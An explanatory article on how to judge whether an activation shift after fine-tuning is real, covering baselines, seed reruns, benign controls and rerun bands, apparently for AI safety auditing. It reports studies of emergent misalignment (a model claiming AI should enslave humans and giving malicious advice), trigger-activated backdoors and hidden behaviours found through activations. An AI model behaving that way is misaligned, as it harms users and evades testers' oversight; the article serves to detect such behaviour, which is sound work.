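# How large an activation shift must be to show that fine-tuning changed a model

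## What an activation shift is and why its size needs a reference

An activation shift is the difference between a language model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, on the same input. Researchers measure it to learn how training changed a model. In AI safety, they mainly want to know whether training left behind something harmful that ordinary testing misses. Measuring the shift is one form of model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. The measurement takes little compute and always produces a number, but deciding how large that number must be to count as a finding is much harder.

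A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation here means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. In models with seven to nine billion parameters, it contains about four thousand numbers.

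Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data. Many experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In a LoRA recipe tested in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026), the added weights came to 0.37% of the model's parameters. A training program generates its random choices from a number called the random seed. In a LoRA run, the seed sets the starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the training examples, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) explains. The seed can change while the data and all other settings stay the same.

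### Why look inside the model

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the standard case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o solely to write insecure code, using 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model also claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. On a set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

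A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example, in which nine tokens of Latin switch the model Gaperon-8B from English to French. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also produce harmful backdoors, where a model acts misaligned only when a trigger such as a specific word appears in the user's message.

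Behavioural tests find a problem only if the testers ask a question that triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

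Activations sometimes reveal a problem that a model's answers do not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the activation differences between 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals, measured on unrelated web text. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. The advantage is probably smaller for realistic training, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found an internal "toxic persona" feature that sometimes signalled misalignment before a model's sampled answers showed any.

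Auditors who measure activations still have to choose which prompts to test, because a dormant backdoor may leave activations on most prompts almost unchanged. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to match a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts where the two models' activations still differed. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored only 3.7, but that is perhaps enough to help an auditor find the trigger.

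### The measurement, step by step

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose $n$ reading prompts, the prompts on which both models will run.
2. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on every prompt.
3. For each prompt, record the activation at one layer $\ell$ and one token position $j$.
4. Average the activations within each model.
5. Subtract the base model's average from the fine-tuned model's average.

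In symbols, with $h^{M}_{\ell,j}(x_i)$ for the activation of model $M$ on prompt $x_i$,

$$\bar h^{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h^{M}_{\ell,j}(x_i), \qquad \Delta = \bar h^{\text{ft}} - \bar h^{\text{base}}.$$

The shift $\Delta$ is still a vector with thousands of coordinates. One way to reduce it to a single number is to take its length,

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \dots + \Delta_H^2},$$

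where $H$ is the number of coordinates. The other way is to project it on a direction, a vector that stands for a trait or concept. An analyst usually builds the direction from defining prompts, half of which evoke the trait while the other half evoke its opposite. With $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ for the two average activations,

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}, \qquad s = \Delta \cdot d.$$

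Persona vectors, which stand for character traits, are directions of this sort.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed this procedure with 115 neutral prompts, reading activations at the final input token in one layer per model. They projected the shift on seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction came from 150 activations on each side, taken from the model before fine-tuning. They repeated the measurement every ten training steps rather than judging the model's answers that often, which is expensive.

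For example, suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and there are two reading prompts. The base model's activations are (2, 1) and (4, 3), so their average is (3, 2). The fine-tuned model's activations are (4, 5) and (8, 7), so their average is (6, 6). The shift is (6, 6) − (3, 2) = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

Suppose the prompts that define a trait have average activations of (5, 2) with the trait and (1, −1) without it. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $d$ = (0.8, 0.6). The shift (3, 4) has a projection onto $d$ of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, so nearly all the movement lies along this direction. Its projection onto another unit direction, (0.8, −0.6), is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The length of a shift measures movement in any direction, whether harmless or harmful. The projection onto $d$ shows how far the activations moved toward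 or away from the trait, but it leaves out any movement at right angles to $d$.

### Why the number alone means little

Fine-tuning that alters a model's weights will alter almost every activation, whatever the training data, so zero is the wrong baseline for these numbers. Nghiem and colleagues saw substantial shifts under benign fine-tuning as well. The useful claim is that something in particular, such as harmful data, shifted the activations further than the fine-tuning recipe would have shifted them anyway.

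Typical activation lengths differed about 80-fold among the models that Nghiem and colleagues compared, so a shift of 5 could be huge in one model and trivial in another. Dividing the shift by the length of the base model's average activation puts the models on a common scale, but the result doesn't measure harm. Two of their fine-tunes of one Llama model moved equally far along the main axis of change, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

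The shift also depends on chance. Suppose we repeat the example fine-tune with another seed and get a shift of (5, 1). Its length is 5.1 and its projection on $d$ is 4.6, both close to the first run's values. But the two fine-tuned models are √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 apart, which is 72% of the length of the first shift. By the distance measure Chen and colleagues used, two real reruns of one recipe were more than half as far from each other as either was from the base model.

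Outputs vary with the seed too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one configuration with only the seed changed, and a benchmark score moved by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They compare this to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of one small Llama model was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Few studies check for this variation because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

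Seed noise can be small compared with the difference between fine-tuning datasets. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a bias score, computed from activations, for models fine-tuned on two datasets with three seeds each. The average scores for the two datasets differed by 0.38, while the standard deviations across seeds were only 0.013 and 0.024. Measuring the seed noise required repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds.

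The measured size of a shift also depends on which token positions and prompts the analyst chooses. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured shifts both at the last prompt token and as an average over all prompt tokens. The average includes information from the whole prompt but can dilute a signal, while the last token often holds the information most relevant to the next word. Minder and colleagues used the first five tokens and found that later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tuning data. Changing the prompts can even change whether fine-tuning is detected. Chen and colleagues easily detected one model's fine-tuning on general text but could not detect it on prompts from the training task, where their measure was much noisier.

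### Where the variation comes from

Six sources of variation matter for a measured shift.

| Source | What varies | What the subtraction does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting weights, data order and small arithmetic differences during training | Nothing: it affects only the fine-tuned model |
| Extraction choices | Layer, token position, way of averaging | Nothing: each choice defines a different shift |
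| Defining prompts | Wording and selection of the prompts behind a direction | Nothing: an error in the direction multiplies the shift |
| Reading prompts | The inputs on which both models run | Removes a prompt's common effect on both models, but not the difference in their responses |
| Trained dictionary | The features through which the analyst reads activations | Removes offsets common to both models, but not the dictionary's blind spots |
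| Hardware | The numerical behaviour of the processor | Removes offsets common to both models if they run on one type of processor |

The seed entry also includes variation that the seed doesn't control. Chen and colleagues trained a model twice with the same seed on identical batches, and the runs matched for five steps before diverging. A rerun therefore reflects all the chance variation in training.

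The dictionary matters only when the analyst uses a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues, for example, ranked 2.1 million features by how much each one's average activation rose after fine-tuning. Such a ranking depends on which features the dictionary contains, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. Chen and colleagues also recomputed their reading of an unchanged base model on another type of graphics processor, and it changed about as much as it would in a rerun.

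### Shared and unshared error

Some errors affect both models alike. Let $\mu_{\text{base}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ft}}$ be the averages that an analyst would obtain with unlimited prompts and unlimited reruns, $c$ an error common to both readings, and $e_{\text{base}}$ and $e_{\text{ft}}$ the errors peculiar to each. The two readings are

$$r_{\text{base}} = \mu_{\text{base}} + c + e_{\text{base}}, \qquad r_{\text{ft}} = \mu_{\text{ft}} + c + e_{\text{ft}},$$

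and their difference is

$$r_{\text{ft}} - r_{\text{base}} = (\mu_{\text{ft}} - \mu_{\text{base}}) + (e_{\text{ft}} - e_{\text{base}}).$$

The subtraction removes the common error $c$. Suppose the reading prompts in the example are unusually technical, which adds (10, −3) to every activation in both models. The averages become (13, −1) and (16, 3), and the shift is still (3, 4). This is why we run both models on the same prompts and hardware. If each model had its own prompts, each would have its own $c$, and the difference between the two errors would look like an effect of training.

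Cancellation works only for errors that add. Both models share the direction $d$, but an error $\varepsilon$ in it multiplies the shift:

$$\Delta \cdot (d + \varepsilon) = \Delta \cdot d + \Delta \cdot \varepsilon.$$

If different defining prompts had given the direction (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.6), the projection in the example would have been 3 instead of 4.8, even with the same models and reading prompts.

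Errors that the models do not share stay in the result, and different remedies reduce them. Using four times as many independently chosen reading prompts halves the error from the choice of prompts, but it doesn't reduce the error from the training seed, because every prompt passes through the same fine-tuned model. For their benchmark, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a sampling error of ±3.4 points from 1,000 test items and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. A shift averaged over ten thousand prompts can therefore be a very precise measurement of one checkpoint but a poor estimate of the recipe's effect.

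Unshared error also inflates the length of a shift, since a length cannot be negative. Suppose fine-tuning had no effect on average, and each of 4,096 coordinates had an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The measured length would be about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, which could look like a substantial shift. The projection on a fixed direction would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

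A threshold for the shift therefore has to come from variation measured in the same units and by the same method as the shift. How large must the shift be relative to each source of variation, and relative to all of them together?

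## Choosing the baseline for a comparison

Whether a shift counts as large depends on the baseline, and each baseline rules out only one explanation for the shift. An analyst needs the model from before fine-tuning to learn whether fine-tuning changed it at all. To learn whether harmful data caused the change, the analyst also needs a model that went through the same training with harmless data.

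| Baseline | What a result beyond it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second reading of the same model | A fault in the measuring procedure | Anything about training |
| The unmodified model | The property was there before fine-tuning | Whether a new seed or harmless data would give the same change |
| Reruns of the same recipe | Chance differences between training runs | Which part of the recipe caused the change, and whether it is harmful |
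| A benign control | Any fine-tuning on these prompts would have done the same | Whether harm, or some other feature of the answers, made the difference |
| Random directions | The shift projects equally well on an arbitrary direction | Whether the direction really stands for the trait |
| Random drift of equal size | A common axis among fine-tunes comes only from the sizes of the shifts and the choice of directions | Whether that axis has anything to do with harm |
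| Shuffled labels | An arbitrary grouping of the same prompts or runs would differ as much | Whether another difference between the groups explains the result |

A shift can exceed one baseline but not another. Suppose the shift from fine-tuning on harmful data lies far outside the rerun band (the range of distances between reruns of one recipe) but matches the shift in a benign control. Then the training reliably changed the model, but there is no sign that the harmful data contributed.

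### The unmodified model

A measurement of the fine-tuned model alone can't show what fine-tuning did, because most of the model's properties were there before fine-tuning. For example, Chen and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, to train Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. They ran the trained model on 500 short texts and used sparse autoencoders to express its activations at layers 14 and 22 as features. For each pair of features, one from each layer, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the product over the texts. They used the 10,000 largest averages as the weighted connections of a graph.

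Shuffling a trained model's weights provides a baseline for testing whether a pattern is accidental, but not whether training caused it. In the reinforcement-trained model, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total weight. Shuffling the weights among the connections 3,000 times gave an average share of 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the trained model was about 20 standard deviations above chance. But the share was already 42.7% in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Training added only 0.2 points, even though accuracy on held-out function calls rose from 53% to about 89%. Without the base model for comparison, a researcher might have wrongly attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning.

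Part of such a finding can remain after comparison with the base model. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 1% of features received 34.7% of the weight before instruction tuning and about 6 percentage points more afterwards. Some of that increase may come from running a chat model on text without its usual chat formatting.

When a model has gone through several training stages, the analyst has to decide which earlier version counts as unmodified. Tulu 3 is a public series of models that starts from Llama-3.1-8B and adds supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in turn. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' graphs as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning had overlaps of 0.96 and 0.91 with the version just before that stage. The overlap between the original Llama model and its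 descendants was only 0.60 to 0.67. Anyone who compared the final model with the original Llama would credit reinforcement learning with changes that mostly came from the earlier stages.

Using the immediate parent as the baseline can hide a harmful trait that the parent already had. Subtracting the parent's activations removes that trait from the measured shift, so the shift may look small even though the fine-tuned model is dangerous.

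An analyst can also compare a model with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Two independent samples of answers from one model should show no difference, and any apparent difference is noise. The test is stricter for activations because reading them requires no random sampling. Chen and colleagues got exactly the same graph when they repeated a reading on the same type of processor. If an unchanged model appears to shift on identical prompts, the analyst should look for a difference in formatting, software or hardware before measuring anything else.

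### Random directions and random drift

Suppose the shift has a positive projection on a direction for power-seeking. Almost any shift will have some projection on almost any direction, so the analyst needs to know how much to expect by accident. For a shift of length $\|\Delta\|$ and a random unit direction $u$ in $H$ dimensions,

$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta \cdot u] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(\Delta \cdot u) = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{H}}.$$

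For a shift of length 5 in 4,096 dimensions, the projection has a standard deviation of 5/64, or about 0.08. A projection of 0.5 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, although it is only a tenth of the shift's length.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, partly because real shifts don't spread evenly over the activation space. In each of Nghiem and colleagues' four main models, five axes accounted for at least 96.9% of the variance in the shifts from fine-tuning. A direction computed from real prompts may overlap with those axes whatever the prompts are about. Directions for unrelated concepts are a harder baseline to beat. Nghiem and colleagues built seven, for qualities such as humour, formality and verbosity, and used them in place of their alignment traits to predict which checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) were misaligned. Predictions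 from the unrelated concepts missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints and those from random directions missed 43.9%, compared with 1.8% for the alignment traits.

A random-drift baseline replaces the measured shift, rather than the direction, with a random one. Nghiem and colleagues used this baseline to check a pattern in 48 fine-tunes, which covered four models, four datasets and three seeds. When they projected each shift onto their seven trait directions, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance. This axis ran mainly towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

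The trait directions overlap, however. A model that moves away from harmlessness will usually appear to move away from honesty too, and this alone could produce a dominant axis. The check had four steps:

1. Replace each fine-tune's shift with a vector of the same length that points in a random direction.
2. Project these random vectors on the same seven trait directions.
3. Find the axis that explains the most variance, and record its share.
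4. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times.

In 95% of the repetitions, the main axis explained no more than 54.5% of the variance. The real figure was 24.1 points higher, so the fine-tunes did move in a common direction. The baseline is high because overlapping directions and a few unusually long shifts can produce much of the apparent structure on their own. An even spread over seven coordinates would put only 14% of the variance on each, and an analyst who used 14% as the reference would greatly overstate the finding.

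Activation shifts can share a direction without that direction being harmful. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless maths problems moved the activations along almost the same line as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and only the distance differed.

Across several model families, narrow fine-tuning also moved the persona vectors for dozens of roles in largely the same direction, so one average shift captured most of the movement. The same shift appeared in a fine-tune that stayed aligned, which suggests that it is a general effect of narrow fine-tuning. Misalignment was associated with a larger shift in the assistant's own vector than in those of the other roles. This association is based on only three to five fine-tunes per family, so it is suggestive at best.

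### Benign controls

If harmless training moves a model in the same direction as harmful training, a shift from the unmodified model could come from either. Comparing the suspect fine-tune with a benign control can separate the two effects, provided that the control matches the fine-tune in everything except the harm.

Nghiem and colleagues ran such an experiment with a dataset about extreme sports. In the dangerous version, the answers were first-person stories that endorsed reckless behaviour. In the benign version, GPT-4o answered the same prompts with stories that took safety seriously. They used each seed to select 1,000 prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of each model on the dangerous answers and another on the benign ones. With four models and three seeds, this made 24 runs.

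The table gives the length of each shift across the seven traits, as a fraction of the length of the base model's average activation. The ranges cover the three seeds.

| Model | Shift, dangerous answers | Shift, benign answers | Benign as share of dangerous | Misaligned answers, dangerous / benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.563–0.574 | 0.401–0.426 | 72% | 22.2% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.271–0.284 | 0.178–0.182 | 65% | 7.4% / 0.5% |
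| Mistral 7B | 0.225–0.236 | 0.080–0.086 | about 36% | 26.4% / 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.381–0.400 | 0.113–0.127 | about 31% | 21.7% / 0% |

Training Llama on harmless stories would have produced nearly three quarters of the distance. The harmless Llama runs moved further than the dangerous runs of the other three models. Any threshold low enough to flag the dangerous Mistral runs, at about 0.23, would also have flagged every harmless Llama run. A threshold chosen for one model is therefore a poor guide for another, even after scaling by the size of the activations.

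The analyst should subtract the control's shift from the suspect's as vectors, or compare their projections on the trait direction, before computing a length, because two shifts can have equal lengths and point in different directions. In the two-coordinate example, the suspect model's shift was (3, 4). If a benign control had a shift of (4, −3), both lengths would be 5, but the two models would be 7.1 apart, and their projections on the trait direction (0.8, 0.6) would be 4.8 and 1.4. The benign Llama runs moved 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, which uses all seven traits, predicted only 21% as much misalignment for them. The remaining 28% should therefore not be read as the share of the shift that came from harmful content.

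A benign control rules out only the factors that the researchers matched. The sports experiment used the same prompts in both conditions, so the topic and wording of the questions cannot explain the difference. The difference comes from the answers, but those may differ in tone or length as well as in how dangerous they are.

Varying the amount of harmful data gives further evidence. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice, raising the harmful share in steps from none to all, and the internal readings in both models moved steadily with that share. This trend is unlikely to be a fluke of one run, but it could reflect a difference in tone between good and bad advice, which would also grow with the harmful share.

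Fine-tuning on harmless data can still produce a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on benign text written by people. Nghiem and colleagues counted a checkpoint as dangerous when more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and nine Mistral checkpoints exceeded that threshold during training on maths problems. They also found that a dataset of number sequences intended to cause misalignment had almost no such effect. Researchers should therefore test the control's behaviour as well as the suspect model's. If the control has become misaligned too, subtracting its shift could hide the change they are looking for.

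### Why the control needs its own seeds

Researchers often train one benign control for each harmful fine-tune, using the same seed for both. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study of behaviour across eight models and thirteen datasets, twelve of which had a benign control with the same prompts. They argue that because the two runs share a seed, training randomness cannot cause a difference between them.

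This claim is too strong because the two runs train on different answers, so their updates differ from the first step, and even exact repeats of a run drift apart. We also can't tell from one pair of runs how much the difference would change with another seed.

The control's own noise goes straight into the comparison. Let $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations, across seeds, of a projection in the dangerous and benign runs. With $k_D$ dangerous runs and $k_B$ benign runs, all independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

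$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{k_D} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{k_B}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 among both the dangerous runs and the controls. With ten dangerous runs and one control, the standard error of the difference in means is √(1/10 + 1/1) = 1.05, and adding more dangerous runs cannot bring it below 1. With six dangerous runs and five controls, which is also eleven fine-tunes, it is √(1/6 + 1/5) = 0.61. If sharing seeds makes paired runs vary together, the true standard error is smaller, but researchers need several pairs to find out whether it does.

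The control may also vary more or less across seeds than the suspect model. In the sports experiment, the benign Llama runs covered a range more than twice as wide as the dangerous ones, while in Qwen the benign range was only about a third as wide as the dangerous one. Three seeds give a rough idea of spread at best, but these figures don't support using one condition's noise in place of the other's.

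With several matched pairs, analysts can also use shuffled labels as a baseline. If the answers made no difference to the distance, the labels "dangerous" and "benign" would be interchangeable within a pair, and either run would be equally likely to have moved further. The dangerous run moved further in all twelve pairs, which would happen by chance once in 2¹² = 4,096 times. For the three pairs from a single model, the same result would happen by chance once in eight times, so those pairs alone are weak evidence. Analysts can also shuffle the labels of the defining prompts to see how large a projection arbitrary groups of prompts would produce.

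### Borrowed baselines

A baseline from one training recipe may not suit another. Reruns and controls take a lot of compute, so researchers may reuse a baseline from a different recipe, which Chen and colleagues call a borrowed null. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B both with LoRA and by updating all the weights, keeping the data, number of steps and learning rate the same. They measured distance as one minus the overlap between two graphs. Reruns with LoRA were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while those with full fine-tuning were 0.095 to 0.126 apart.

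The LoRA models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. This shift is clearly beyond their own rerun band, but it would not count as a change if compared with the rerun band for full fine-tuning.

Borrowing a rerun band from another setup can also create a false detection. After 12 steps of preference training, four versions of the same Qwen model were 0.032 to 0.034 from their base, at the edge of the rerun band for that recipe. Reruns of a LoRA fine-tune on Llama were 0.022 to 0.026 apart. Judged by the Llama band, all four Qwen models would seem to have clearly changed.

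Using a baseline from a different training method sometimes makes little difference. The LoRA result was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average of its own reruns and 19.8 beyond the average for the reinforcement learning runs. But confirming that the two baselines agreed required building both.

A benign control can also come from a different training run, such as a much shorter one. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their main monitors on runs with 1,000 examples. When they trained on 5,000 harmless instructions instead, an alarm that used only the distance along the dominant axis wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, because the longer training had moved the models far along that axis.

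For many released models, the right baseline, reruns of the same training, doesn't exist. The Tulu 3 developers published only one checkpoint from their preference-training stage, which used 271,000 pairs of answers and updated all the weights. Chen and colleagues had reruns of a small LoRA version trained on 398 pairs, but chose not to apply the range of shifts from those reruns to the public model. Auditors of other developers' models will often have the same problem. They can report how far fine-tuning shifted the activations, but can't say whether a rerun would have shifted them as far unless the developer supplies reruns or the means to make them.

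## Repeating the fine-tune to measure run-to-run spread

An analyst who can repeat the training can measure how much of a shift comes from chance. The method has five steps:

1. Train $k$ reruns from the same base model, with the same data and settings but different random seeds.
2. Run the base model and every rerun on the same reading prompts, using the same layer, token position and type of processor.
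3. Measure the distance between every two reruns. There are $k(k-1)/2$ of these distances, and their range is the rerun band.
4. Measure the distance from the base model to each rerun with the same formula.
5. Count how many of these $k$ distances are larger than every distance in the band.

The two runs in the earlier two-coordinate example had shifts of (3, 4) and (5, 1). Suppose a third run has a shift of (4, 2). The three runs are 5.0, 5.1 and 4.5 from the base model, and 1.4, 2.2 and 3.6 from each other. All three distances from the base model lie outside the band, so fine-tuning moved the model further than the runs differ from each other.

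An analyst can use the same band for an existing checkpoint if they know its recipe. Chen and colleagues started with one fine-tuned model, reran its recipe four times, and checked whether the original model was also further from the base than the reruns were from each other.

### What has to change between reruns

If the reruns hold a source of randomness fixed, the measured spread is usually too small, and ordinary variation can look like a real shift. Reruns of a LoRA fine-tune therefore need new starting values for the adapter (the small set of added weights) and a new order for the training examples.

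Researchers can easily reseed the data order but miss the adapter's starting values, or the reverse. For their original model, Chen and colleagues set only the training program's seed, which fixed the data order but not the starting values. For the reruns, they set the seed before building the model, so it controlled both.

Their preference-training runs had the opposite problem, because every run used the same data order. They later did four more runs with reshuffled data, and the standard deviation of the distances between runs rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019. One of the four fixed-order runs had been outside its band, but none of the reshuffled runs was outside theirs.

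Everything else in the recipe should stay the same. Some researchers also use the seed to select the training examples, as in the extreme-sports experiment. Their spread then includes variation from sampling different data, so it suits claims about a type of data but is too broad for claims about one dataset.

Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a run exactly, because the additions can happen in a different order and computers round after each one. Many models train in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight binary digits of precision, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

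A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists further causes of variation between runs, including software that chooses between algorithms automatically and parallel operations that update a shared value in no fixed order. It also cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of a model's initial parameters can lead to a vastly different final model.

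This is probably why two of Chen and colleagues' runs with the same seed and the same batches separated after five steps. Repeating a run with its old seed therefore captures some of the noise, but leaves out the variation from the adapter and the data order. For the same reason, a recorded seed can't replace a saved checkpoint. Chen and colleagues had deleted one of their six reinforcement learning checkpoints, so they had only five when they recomputed all the graphs.

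A few reruns can also miss rare outcomes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-2 with three seeds on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. One run showed no damage, another performed 11% worse, and the third collapsed. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 66% chance that four reruns will include no collapse.

### Comparing activations instead of weights

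Comparing the weights of the reruns directly requires no prompts, but it can overstate how much the reruns differ in behavior, because two LoRA runs can have very different weights and still do nearly the same thing.

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 seeds of a model that predicts brain activity. The weight updates from different seeds were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934 across seeds. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices. The one that determines which input directions the adapter can use starts with random values and changes little in training, so the weight updates differ between seeds.

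*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Updates from two seeds had cosines of 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, but their main output directions agreed at 0.99, and moving gradually from one update to the other revealed no barrier. The weight updates differed less in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), where updates for the same model and task had an average absolute cosine of 0.424 across seeds.

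Agreement between activations from different seeds also depends on the layer. In the brain-encoding model, it rose from 0.355 at the first layer to 0.595 by the sixteenth, and reached 0.860 at the layer that supplied the predictions. The spread across reruns at one layer is therefore a poor estimate of the spread at another.

### Rerun bands for three kinds of training

Chen and colleagues built rerun bands for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. They compared models by their co-activation graphs, each with 10,000 connections between features that tend to be strongly active on the same texts.

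The edge-Jaccard distance between two models is one minus the overlap of their graphs. If two graphs with 10,000 connections each share 9,817 of them, they have 10,183 distinct connections in total, so the distance is 1 − 9,817/10,183 = 0.036. The same reasoning about the band applies to the length of an activation shift, although that is a different measure.

The supervised runs trained for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calls. The preference optimisation runs used DPO to train the model to favour the better answer in each of 398 pairs. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO for 100 to 300 steps. In the table, "outside" is the number of models whose distance from the base exceeded every distance between reruns.

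| Training | Reruns in band | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| The same recipe with more reruns | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| Supervised, all weights, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| Supervised, LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
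| Preference, LoRA, 12 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference, LoRA, 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference, LoRA, 60 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights, Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the graph. Two reruns differed from each other in roughly 180 of their 10,000 connections, while each differed from the base model in about 300. The first row lists five models outside a four-run band because it includes the original checkpoint.

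The result also held for Llama, a different model with a different family of sparse autoencoders. Chen and colleagues had specified the test before computing any Llama results. Even the Llama rerun closest to the base model was 1.7 times as far from the base as the two most different reruns were from each other.

When Chen and colleagues increased the number of supervised reruns from four to twenty, the band became about two and a half times as wide, but all twenty runs were still outside it. Adding runs can only widen a range, so a band from four runs probably understates the variation. The supervised result is far enough outside the band to allow for this, but a result just beyond the edge of a four-run band could easily end up inside the band after more reruns.

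Preference optimisation left runs near the edge of the band. Three runs fell outside it after 12 training steps, one after 29 and three after 60, while the average distance from the base barely changed (0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342). Chen and colleagues got these counts after computing every graph on one type of processor. Their earlier counts, made before that change, were none, two and four, which looked like an effect that grew with training.

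None of the reinforcement learning runs was outside its band, although training had greatly improved the model's function calling. Their activations had also moved, by an average of 25.5 at each token, compared with 41.9 after supervised fine-tuning. But on the graph measure, the base model was no further from the reinforcement learning runs than some of those runs were from each other.

The reinforcement learning band was also wider than seed noise alone would make it, because the runs differed in length and one used a different reward. This made a real shift harder to detect, so Chen and colleagues call the result a non-detection and don't claim that reinforcement learning caused no shift.

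### Checking other measures

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with five measures, or readouts. The first was edge-Jaccard distance, and the other four were:

- **Weighted edge cosine** compares the strengths of the graph's connections, not just which connections are present.
- **Feature difference** compares the average activity of each sparse-autoencoder feature.
- **Direct activation distance** compares two models' layer-22 activations on the same texts and needs no autoencoder.
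- **Linear CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares how each model arranges the texts relative to each other in activation space, ignoring rotation and overall scale.

The entries show how many models each measure placed outside its own rerun band.

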